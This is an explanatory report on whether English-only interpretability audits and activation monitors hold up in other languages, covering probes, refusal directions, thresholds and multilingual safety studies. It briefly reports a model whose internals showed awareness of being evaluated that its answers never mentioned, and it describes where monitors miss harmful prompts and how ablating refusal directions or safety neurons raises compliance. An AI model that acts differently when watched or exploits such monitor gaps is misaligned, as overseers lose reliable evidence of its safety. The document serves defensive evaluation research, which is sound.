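# What English-only interpretability audits can certify about language models used in other languages

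## What an internal audit measures and what it would mean to certify a model

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, after training on a large collection of writing. Developers do most of their safety training and testing in English, but people also use the models in Swahili, Telugu, Polish and many other languages. An internal audit examines the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, as well as its answers, to support a claim about the model's safety. The same tools can also run as a monitor, which flags harmful requests or answers while the model is in use, as Google now does in its Gemini models. How much an English audit establishes about other languages depends on what the tools measure.

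### Why auditors look inside a model

The usual way to test a model is to give it prompts and grade the answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists four weaknesses of this method. Test questions leak into training data and inflate the scores. A model can reach correct answers through a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs. It may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. And answers alone do not show developers which part of the model to change to remove one capability and keep the rest.

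Models may behave differently when they are being tested, and this is already a practical concern. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that used a tool to turn the model's internal numbers into text. In some cases, those numbers indicated that the model was under evaluation, although its answers never mentioned it. Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to how a model reaches its answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

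Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a reliable audit. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of answers cannot distinguish some safe models from some unsafe ones, and that internal data may reduce this ambiguity without removing it. Tools that use internal data have also had mixed results in practice. In *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI agent searches for behaviours that researchers have planted in a model, these tools did worse than the best tools that used only outputs.

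Auditors have a further reason to examine a model's internals when it is used outside English, because a harmless answer may only mean that the model did not understand the question. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) sorted the non-harmful answers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In English, 70.1% of these answers were genuine refusals. In Swahili, 43.6% were genuine refusals and 54.2% were failures to produce a usable answer. An auditor who counted only harmful answers would have mistaken those failures for safe behavior.

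### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector in a series of steps called layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that appears in several of the multilingual experiments, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. Each layer has two main components. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Both components add their output to the existing vector and leave the rest in place:

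h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Auditors often take the activation of the last token in the prompt, because attention at that position can draw on all the earlier tokens. The model has not yet written any of its answer, so the activation reflects what it has computed about the request.

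### Probes, directions and dictionary features

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, give a typical recipe. They ran 200 harmful and 250 harmless English prompts through the model, recorded the last-token activation at every layer, and fitted a logistic regression at each one. A logistic regression learns a weight for each number in the activation, adds up the weighted numbers, and converts the total into a probability:

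p(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The prompt is x, the weights are w and the offset is b. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where the label y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. This loss is small when the probe gives harmful prompts a probability near 1 and harmless ones a probability near 0. With 450 prompts and 3,584 weights, many settings of w would fit the training data perfectly, including some that rely on accidental features of those prompts. Balani and Panda therefore penalised large weights and scored each English prompt with a probe that had not been trained on it. For other languages, they kept the English weights and fed in activations from translated prompts. A tool's transfer is how well it works under those conditions, without retraining.

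A harmfulness direction is simpler. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, average the activations of harmful prompts to get μ_H, average those of harmless prompts to get μ_N, and scale the difference to length 1:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The harmfulness score of a new prompt is s(x) = h(x)·v, which measures how far the prompt's activation h(x) lies along the direction v from the harmless average towards the harmful one. This direction is a one-dimensional probe computed only from the two averages, so the only data behind it are the prompts that the researchers chose to average.

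Unlike probes and directions, a sparse autoencoder does not require anyone to name the property in advance. It is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite each activation h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes z = f(W_in h + b_in), where f is a simple nonlinear function and z gives the strength of each entry. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_out z. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term keeps the rebuilt activation close to the original and the second pushes most of z to zero. Each column of W_out is a dictionary feature, a direction in the model's activation space. To label a feature, researchers or an automated pipeline collect the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common. If those texts are all in English, the label describes what the feature does in English.

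### Scores, thresholds and alarms

All of these tools produce a score, which can be evaluated in two ways. The first is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The second uses a threshold, which a working monitor needs to decide when to raise an alarm. The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that score above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that do.

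Suppose a probe scores five harmful and five harmless prompts in English, and an auditor sets the threshold at 5.5. In a second language, every score is three points lower.

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUROC | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9, 8, 7, 6, 4 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.96 | 80% | 0% |
| Second language | 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 0, −1, −2, −3 | 0.96 | 20% | 0% |

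The harmful prompt scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, which gives an AUROC of 24/25, or 0.96. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same in both languages and computing it requires no threshold. But with its threshold still at 5.5, the monitor misses four out of five harmful prompts in the second language. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 for that language would restore the 80%, but the auditor has to know that the scores have moved.

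A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many harmful prompts when false alarms have to be rare. They usually do, because a 1% false alarm rate on a million harmless prompts produces 10,000 false alarms. Balani and Panda cite a result in which ShieldGemma-9B, a model built to classify harmful text, reached an AUROC of 0.939 but detected only 30.4% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, therefore chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted mix of misses and false alarms, with false alarms weighted most heavily.

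### Resource levels and the shortage of labelled data

High-resource languages have a lot of text in models' training data, and low-resource languages have little. Developers rarely publish the exact mixture, so Aziz and colleagues instead use each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They call a language high-resource if its share is above 1% (e.g. German, Polish and Japanese), medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1% (e.g. Hindi, Thai and Arabic), and low-resource if it is below 0.1% (e.g. Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba).

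The cut-offs make the labels look more settled than they are. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, count Hindi as low-resource. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, treat Swahili as a middle case despite its small share of the web, because researchers have built a fair number of datasets for it. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) makes a similar point about Polish and Thai, which have far more language technology than Yoruba. A finding about "low-resource languages" therefore describes only the particular languages in the sample.

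Labelled safety data in languages other than English is scarcer still. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets released by December 2024 and found that 113 of them, or 78.5%, were only in English. Ten were only in Chinese, and 16 covered English and at least one other language. The widest covered 106 languages, but its test cases were automatically translated from English. This is probably partly because of who makes the data. About half of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them, and the five universities and non-profit institutes with the most datasets were all American. Reuse also brings English data into newer datasets, since 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 drew wholly or partly on older ones.

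The imbalance has continued since that review. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which introduces a safety dataset in 60 languages, still describes safety training as heavily focused on English. Research on model internals has the same imbalance. *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025) found that work on low-resource languages mostly consists of simple applications of off-the-shelf methods.

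### The four steps behind an audit's claim

To certify that a monitor detects harmful requests, an auditor has to establish four things:

1. The model's activations represent the property, here harmfulness.
2. The tool detects that property and not something that happens to accompany it.
3. The threshold is in the right place.
4. The test prompts resemble the prompts that people will actually send.

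The claim needs all four, and each can hold in English and fail elsewhere.

Representation can fail if the model does not understand the language well enough. Li and colleagues trained separate probes in each of 16 languages to distinguish true from false statements about where cities are. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe was 99% accurate in English and 98% in French, but 50% in Hindi and 39% in Tamil. Each probe was trained in the language it was tested on, so the gap cannot come from using an English probe on other languages. However, the Tamil figure is below chance, which a weak representation alone would not produce, so some of the gap may come from the machine-translated data. The models also date from 2024.

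Even where the activations represent the property, an English tool may miss it because the information may lie along a different direction in another language. Li and colleagues found that probe weights for German and French were very similar to each other, while those for Tamil resembled neither. The tool may also never have detected harm, even in English. Balani and Panda reached an AUROC of 0.688 using prompt length alone to separate harmful from harmless prompts in one commonly used English pairing. A probe that relies on such a cue will do well on an English test, but the cue may not be related to harm in the same way after translation.

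A threshold set on one test set can fail on another, even in the same language. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one English test set. On four models, the same threshold caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another English set, because those prompts received lower scores. Changing the language can also change the scores. Aziz and colleagues report that harmful prompts in low-resource languages score lower.

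The remaining issue is how closely the test prompts match real ones. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, in a setting where language was not the issue. An auditor who translates an English test set adds another mismatch, because translated requests keep the names, places and concerns of the original. *How I Aligned Your Model* compared plain translations with versions that used local people and places, and the local versions exposed failures that the translations had missed. That experiment graded the models' answers rather than a probe, but a translated test set for a probe has the same weakness.

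### False assurance

An English audit can establish all four steps for English. Stating the result without that limit is false assurance, a claim about a model's safety that goes beyond the languages in which the auditor tested it. For example, "This monitor detects 95% of harmful requests" is false assurance if every test prompt was in English. The claim might also be true in Amharic, but the audit would give no reason to believe so.

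A list of the languages in which a model was evaluated does not show how rigorous each evaluation was. Onuoha and colleagues write that when readers are told a model "has been evaluated" in many languages, they assume each evaluation was nearly as rigorous as the English one. When the researchers examined safety datasets one language at a time, they found that a large total could include only a few hundred prompts for a single low-resource language, all machine-translated and checked by one person.

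Researchers disagree about how much of the chain still holds in other languages. One view is that an English audit carries over because languages share the internal representations that the tools detect. Aziz and colleagues argue that the signal carries over, so a monitor mainly needs a new alarm threshold for each language. Balani and Panda argue that the signal weakens in low-resource languages and that changing the threshold cannot fully fix this.

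## The view that an English audit carries over because languages share representations

If a model stores a concept once and uses it in every language, a tool that detects the concept in English will detect it in the others too. A developer could then audit in English, where most of the labelled data is, and cover even languages that have no test prompts. There are good reasons to expect such sharing. A model has a limited number of weights, and one representation of "plural" or "weapon" takes up fewer of them than a separate one for each language. Models trained mostly on English also do fairly well in other languages, which would be surprising if they had to learn everything again from the small amount of text in each.

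A simple equation shows what has to be true for the audit to carry over. For a prompt in language L, write the activation as

h = m_L + y·g_L·v_L + e

Here y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and m_L is the average activation of harmless prompts in language L. v_L is the harmfulness direction, g_L is the gap between the harmful and harmless averages along that direction, and e is everything else that varies between prompts. An English audit carries over in full if the direction is the same as in English, the gap is still large compared with the spread of e, and the harmless average is at the same point along the direction, so that the English threshold still works. Most of the evidence for this view is about the first condition, that the direction is the same.

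### Shared features and shared layers

The most detailed evidence of shared storage comes from grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, which was trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They then trained a probe for each combination of language and grammatical concept (e.g. gender, number or tense) and listed the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced it. For the same concept, the lists for two languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 features, or 50% of all the features on either list. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

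To check that the probes depended on these features, Brinkmann and colleagues switched them off. Switching off the features that appeared on the lists of at least two languages lowered the Llama probes' average performance to 61%, which is close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%. However, each probe was tested only in the language it was trained in. The results therefore show that probes in different languages use common features, which is weaker evidence than showing that an English probe works in Turkish.

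Larger models may share more features between languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites activated each time. If this trend continues, experiments on small open models understate how much the largest current models share. But the evidence for it compares only two models, and the languages Anthropic names are English, French and Chinese, which all have a great deal of training text.

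Sharing also depends on the layer. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They split the models' computation into features with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of the MLPs. For each feature they measured p_l, the share of its activity that came from language l, and computed

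H = −Σ p_l log p_l

The score is zero for a feature active in only one language and highest for a feature equally active in all five. Scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The pattern appeared with every mixture of languages, in a model trained on no English, and in Llama-3.2-1B. So shared representations in the middle layers do not seem to depend on English dominating the training data.

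The same models still performed worse outside English. In Arabic, the tokenizer often split words into small fragments, which the early layers (up to layer 3) had to piece back together. Harrasse and colleagues also found that the late features that turn shared meanings into words of a particular language were too weak. A concept can therefore have a shared representation that an Arabic prompt activates less reliably than an English prompt does.

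### Refusal directions and safety neurons

The most relevant experiments are those on refusal, which is more closely related to safety than grammar is. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages, including German, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They computed a refusal direction the same way as a harmfulness direction, but chose the version that most affected whether the model refused. They then weakened or strengthened that direction inside the model and counted how often the model complied with 572 harmful prompts in each language.

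Wang and colleagues found that weakening the English direction raised compliance in all 13 languages and all four model families they tested. Weakening directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect, with compliance close to or above 90% in nearly every language. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. These results are the best evidence for the view because they concern a safety behaviour and cover seven writing systems.

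Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma lowered compliance in Yoruba from 58%, but only to 28%. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, in which the model already refuses reliably. This is a serious restriction for an auditor because it excludes the languages that most need a monitor.

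Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for the individual components behind refusals. They searched the attention weights of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B for "safety neurons", which strongly affect the output on harmful prompts but not on ordinary ones. They counted a neuron as shared if it met this test both in English and in another language. Disabling the shared neurons in Qwen raised the average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils) in non-English languages from 18.1% to 27.6%. Disabling the same number of random neurons raised it only to 18.4%.

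A good deal of the safety behaviour in Qwen and Llama seems to depend on neurons that other languages do not share with English, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that these languages rely strictly on the shared ones. Disabling all the safety neurons found in each language raised Qwen's attack success rate by 25.9 percentage points, while disabling only the shared ones raised it by 9.5. In Llama, the increases were 36.8 and 6.4 points. The comparison is rough because the larger figures include English and the smaller ones do not.

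A later study, *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), found a much stronger dependence. It traced pathways of connected safety neurons through the MLP layers and compared English with nine other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Nepali. Disabling the pathways shared with English raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 32.5% to 91.7%. How much languages appear to share therefore depends heavily on which components researchers examine. But both studies found that the overlap with English varies between languages and that models are less safe in languages with less overlap.

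Zhang and colleagues also tried safety training on English data alone. On one benchmark, the attack success rate, averaged over all their test languages, fell from 30.2% to 7.2% in Llama but rose from 7.8% to 42.9% in Gemma-2-9B. If every language used the same safety mechanism in the same way, English training should have helped both models.

### Unsafe tool calls in five languages

The most systematic test of transfer between pairs of languages concerns tool calls, which are a model's instructions to other software, for example to filter job applicants. A model can refuse in words and still make a harmful call. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (*PRISM*, October 2026) computed a separate direction associated with unsafe tool calls for each of Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. They tested each direction in all five languages, including 20 cases where the direction came from a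 different language. Strengthening the direction produced more unsafe calls in all 20 cases for Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, and in 19 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The size of the effect differed a lot between models. In Qwen, the average increase was 63.7 percentage points in other languages and 59.4 in the language the direction came from, so the effect carried over in full. In Llama, about half carried over, with increases of 13.8 points in other languages and 24.3 in the original one. Pushing Llama the other way to prevent unsafe calls reduced them by 20.0 points in other languages and 44.4 in the original one. The effect in Ministral also carried over, but it was only about 6 points to begin with.

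The depth of the intervention may explain the difference between Qwen and Llama. Bonás and colleagues intervened at layer 18 of 32 in Qwen and layer 26 of 32 in Llama, and Harrasse and colleagues found more language-specific features in late layers. Nobody has tested this explanation, and two models are too few to support it.

Transfer also varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. In Qwen, the Spanish direction raised unsafe calls in Portuguese by 87.4 points, while the English direction raised them in Spanish by only 20.0. In Llama, directions from other languages reduced unsafe calls in Hindi by 5.4 points, while Hindi's own direction reduced them by 39.6. Transfer was weakest for English and Hindi, whose directions were also the least similar to the others. This is a problem for the view because developers do most of their auditing in English. On these results, a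 developer would probably learn more about a model's behavior in Portuguese from a Spanish audit than from an English one.

The experiment has important limits. The 40 test scenarios came from only 19 groups of related requests. Language models judged which calls were unsafe, and no human checked their judgments. A direction pooled from all five languages also affected behaviour in Arabic, which had contributed no data, but only 11 of the scenarios existed in Arabic.

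### Why steering a model is a different test from detecting harm

The studies of refusal and tool calls all use steering, in which researchers change a model's activations and observe its behavior. A monitor instead has to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using unchanged activations. Steering can succeed without distinguishing them because it applies the same kind of change to every prompt. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of strengthening refusals on harmful prompts, and a change that made the model refuse everything would have done equally well on that test.

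The equation at the start of this section makes the difference concrete. Suppose that prompts of each kind vary along the direction in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The AUROC is then

AUROC = Φ(g_L / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap in English is 3σ, the AUROC is 0.98. If another language has exactly the same direction but a gap of only 1σ, it is 0.76. Steering could work well in both languages, since a strong enough push makes up for a small gap.

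There are signs that the gap does shrink. Wang and colleagues measured how well harmful and harmless prompts separate, using the silhouette score. For each prompt, this compares a, the average distance to prompts of the same kind, with b, the average distance to prompts of the other kind:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.50 in English, 0.24 in Thai, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.22 in German. So the groups were much less clearly separated even in German, where the model refuses almost as reliably as in English and the refusal direction is nearly parallel to the English one.

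These scores are only a rough guide to how well a probe would work. They use distances across the whole activation, while a probe can ignore everything irrelevant to harm, so a probe might still have a high AUROC in a language that scored 0.22. The scores also match behaviour poorly. Yoruba scored 0.32 in the same model, higher than German, although the model complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba.

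Steering results can even be misleading about what a direction represents, because a direction can change behaviour a great deal and still be useless as a detector. As a control, Bonás and colleagues computed a direction from shuffled labels, so it had no systematic link to unsafe calls. In Llama-3.1-70B, this direction raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, while the real direction, carried over from the 8-billion-parameter model, raised them by 27.5. Random directions had almost no effect.

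The view has some direct support from research on detection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested probes for prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while carrying out a task. On Qwen3-8B, a probe trained in English had an AUROC of 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese. A probe trained in Chinese reached 0.976 in Chinese, less than 0.04 higher than the English-trained probe. Part of that gap may not be due to language, because the model sometimes took different steps in the two versions of a task.

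The evidence from grammar probes is similar. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes that learned to recognise grammatical sentences in English also worked to some extent in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well. This makes English look like a good language to transfer from, which is the opposite of what the tool-calling study found. But every language in these two detection studies has plenty of training text. Balani and Panda found weaker transfer when they tested English harmfulness probes on low-resource languages.

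### Why sharing on average is not enough

A model might share 80% of its features between English and Swahili, but the feature an auditor needs could be among the other 20%. Brinkmann and colleagues found more overlap for concepts that more of the languages have, such as grammatical number, and the highest overlap they observed was 50%. They count a feature as multilingual if only two languages share it, so a feature common to French and German would qualify without showing whether the model uses it in Turkish.

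Languages may share representations of harm less than those of grammar, because harm takes more forms and some of them are local. In a Qwen model that processes both images and text, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found only moderate overlap between the safety neurons of different languages. High-resource languages had more of these neurons in layers 25 to 35. The model relied more on shared neurons for textual risks than for risks that came mainly from an image, so the amount of sharing varied even within safety.

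The choice of languages also favours the view. Anthropic named only three languages, and neither the tool-calling study nor the transcoder study included a low-resource language by the Common Crawl cut-offs. On a common 0-to-5 scale of language resources, Polish is at 4, Thai at 3 and Yoruba at 2. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14 that Wang and colleagues used, and the only one that behaved differently.

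### A direct check on Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Results from Yoruba alone cannot show whether the problem is specific to Yoruba or common to low-resource languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (October 2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment in Belarusian (3 on the same scale) and in Bashkir and Tajik (both 1). It tested only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In English, the unmodified model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests, and the silhouette score was 0.356.

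| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Compliance after strengthening the English refusal direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The English direction increased refusals in all three languages. It restored them almost completely in Belarusian. In Bashkir and Tajik it cut compliance by about half, and the model still answered four in ten harmful requests.

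Weakening the direction is harder to interpret, because the model already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik and had little room to get worse. The study therefore divides the increase in compliance by the largest increase possible:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

By this measure, the English direction had nearly its full effect in Belarusian and about 80% to 90% of it in Bashkir and Tajik. So the English direction transfers fairly well, even to languages with very little training text.

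Transfer from other languages to English was much worse. The Belarusian direction worked on English, but the Bashkir one barely changed the model's behaviour in English, and neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction increased compliance in its own language. The study's conclusion that both fail in every language tested is too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. A strict reading of universality would require every language to yield the refusal direction equally well, and these languages did not.

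The most important result for an auditor may be that the English direction lines up with the Bashkir and Tajik directions at different layers. At layer 30, where the English direction worked best, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to it (a cosine similarity of about −0.01, where 1 means identical). The two lined up around layers 35 to 40, while the best match for Tajik was around layers 20 to 25. The model may therefore carry a usable signal in these languages at layers that an English audit would not check. This could also explain part of the poor separation in the table, since the study measured it at layer 30.

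These results come from one model, and some may not hold in others. Yoruba had a silhouette score of 0.085 here but 0.29 in the smaller Qwen model that Wang and colleagues used, so the measure varies considerably with the model and the layer. The prompts were also machine translations, which the author, Anastasiia Ivanova, checked using non-native knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Ivanova had the least confidence in the Bashkir text.

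An experiment on refusal also cannot show why a model answers a harmful request. Wang and colleagues point to evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. When Qwen answers 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and not acted on it. In the second case, a harmfulness probe could still work even though the refusal direction looks broken.

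## The view that the signal carries over but the alarm threshold does not

If a model's activations clearly signal harm even when it answers a harmful request in Tajik, a monitor can still catch the request, as long as someone sets the monitor's threshold correctly for Tajik.

On this view, the direction v_L in the equation h = m_L + y·g_L·v_L + e is much the same in every language and the gap g_L stays large, but the harmless average m_L changes between languages, which shifts every score.

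### Refusals and harmfulness scores in 23 languages

The main evidence comes from Aziz and colleagues, who tested three open models in 10 high-resource, 7 medium-resource and 6 low-resource languages. They took their prompts from PolyRefuse, the machine-translated dataset that Wang and colleagues built for their refusal experiments, and used Google Translate to add nine more languages. The test set in each language has 572 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

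| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The lowest figure for a single language was 4.4%, for Qwen in Amharic. Refusals of harmless requests rose instead, from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so whether it refused depended little on whether the request was harmful.

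Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the answers as refusals or non-refusals. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 of its classifications of answers in low-resource languages by hand and agreed with 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had counted an answer as a refusal and the researchers had not. The true refusal rates in these languages are therefore probably a little lower than the table shows.

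Aziz and colleagues tested whether the activations still carried information about harm by computing one harmfulness direction per model from prompts in all ten high-resource languages. They took the direction from the layer where removing it reduced refusals most (layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and used it to score the test prompts in every language. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values were far above chance. It was high in several cases where the model refused few of the harmful prompts. The AUROC is based on the dataset's own labels, so errors by the refusal judge do not affect it.

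The title *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* overstates the paper's evidence. The experiments show that a complete absence of information about harm does not explain many of the failures, but they do not show that the information is as good in Khmer as in German. The paper acknowledges that some languages may need better representations. Balani and Panda also object that easy negatives such as the Alpaca prompts make a detector look better in low-resource languages than it is.

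The scores themselves moved. In all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than harmful prompts in high-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues then added the direction to Qwen's activations in increasing amounts:

h ← h + λv, with λ between 0 and 3

Refusals recovered in many low-resource settings, but those languages needed a larger λ to reach their highest refusal rate, as expected if their prompts start with lower values along the direction.

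### How a shift defeats an English threshold

Suppose that the scores of harmless English prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts a bell curve with mean 3 and the same spread. An auditor sets the threshold at 2.33. Only 1% of harmless prompts score above it, and 75% of harmful prompts do. In a second language, both averages fall by 1. The harmful prompts now have a mean of 2, and the share above 2.33 is

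1 − Φ(2.33 − 2) = 1 − Φ(0.33) ≈ 37%

Detection has halved, but the AUROC is still 0.98 because the distance between the two curves has not changed. Lowering the threshold by 1, to 1.33, brings detection back to 75% with the same 1% of false alarms. An auditor who looked only at AUROC would not see that the threshold needed lowering.

Changing the threshold cannot always fix this loss of detection. If only the harmful scores fall by 1, detection at a threshold of 2.33 is again 37%, but lowering the threshold to 1.33 now falsely flags 9% of the harmless prompts. The table compares these cases and one in which all the scores rise.

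| Case | Mean score, harmless / harmful | AUROC | Detection at 2.33 | False alarms at 2.33 | False alarms once the threshold gives 75% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 / 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 1% | 1% |
| All scores fall by 1 | −1 / 2 | 0.98 | 37% | 0.04% | 1% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1 | 0 / 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 1 / 4 | 0.98 | 95% | 9% | 1% |

This view is right only if the second row is the typical case. Aziz and colleagues mostly describe a fall in the harmful scores, which fits both the second and third rows. The AUROC is a better guide to which row applies, and 0.85 is low for a monitor that has to keep false alarms rare. If the harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.85 means their averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would then detect only about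 19% of harmful prompts, even with its threshold in exactly the right place.

The table also suggests an easy check that requires no harmful prompts in the language. When all the scores fall, false alarms almost disappear, and an operator could notice that in ordinary traffic.

Scores can also rise in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early version of a text classifier whose developers had translated only the harmful half of their training data. The classifier then treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it scored a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. With such a detector, a threshold set on English text would produce a large number of false alarms. Setting the threshold a little lower for every language other than English therefore would not solve the problem.

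When an English threshold fails in Swahili, the change of language may not cause all of the error, since thresholds also fail between English test sets. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read activations. Thresholds meant to give a false-alarm rate of 10% gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

### Choosing a new threshold from a few labelled examples

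If the direction still works and only the threshold is wrong, the correction should need very little data. Aziz and colleagues tested this in the six low-resource languages:

1. Keep the direction from the high-resource languages, and use it to score a few harmful prompts and the same number of harmless ones in the target language.
2. Choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on those examples.
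3. Fix that threshold and measure F1 on test prompts in the same language that played no part in the choice.

F1 combines the detection rate R with the precision P, which is the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. As a baseline, they also tried the threshold that worked best on the high-resource data, without using any examples from the target language.

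That baseline threshold was often badly placed, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two examples of each kind were often enough to improve it. Using the same examples to compute a new direction in the target language usually gave worse results. A likely reason is that a threshold is a single number, while a direction in Qwen has 3,584, and two prompts provide very little information about most of them.

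Aziz and colleagues also built a slightly richer detector, which scores each prompt along ten directions derived from the high-resource languages and combines the scores with a logistic regression. With the same number of examples, it beat a random direction in all three models, so the improvement did not come from the new threshold alone. In the table below, the first two columns of figures show the detector's average F1 when the extra examples came from the target language and when they came from a different low-resource language. The last column shows the share of harmful low-resource prompts it flagged after 32 examples of each kind in the target language.

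| Model | F1, examples from the same language | F1, examples from another low-resource language | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 | 67.9% |

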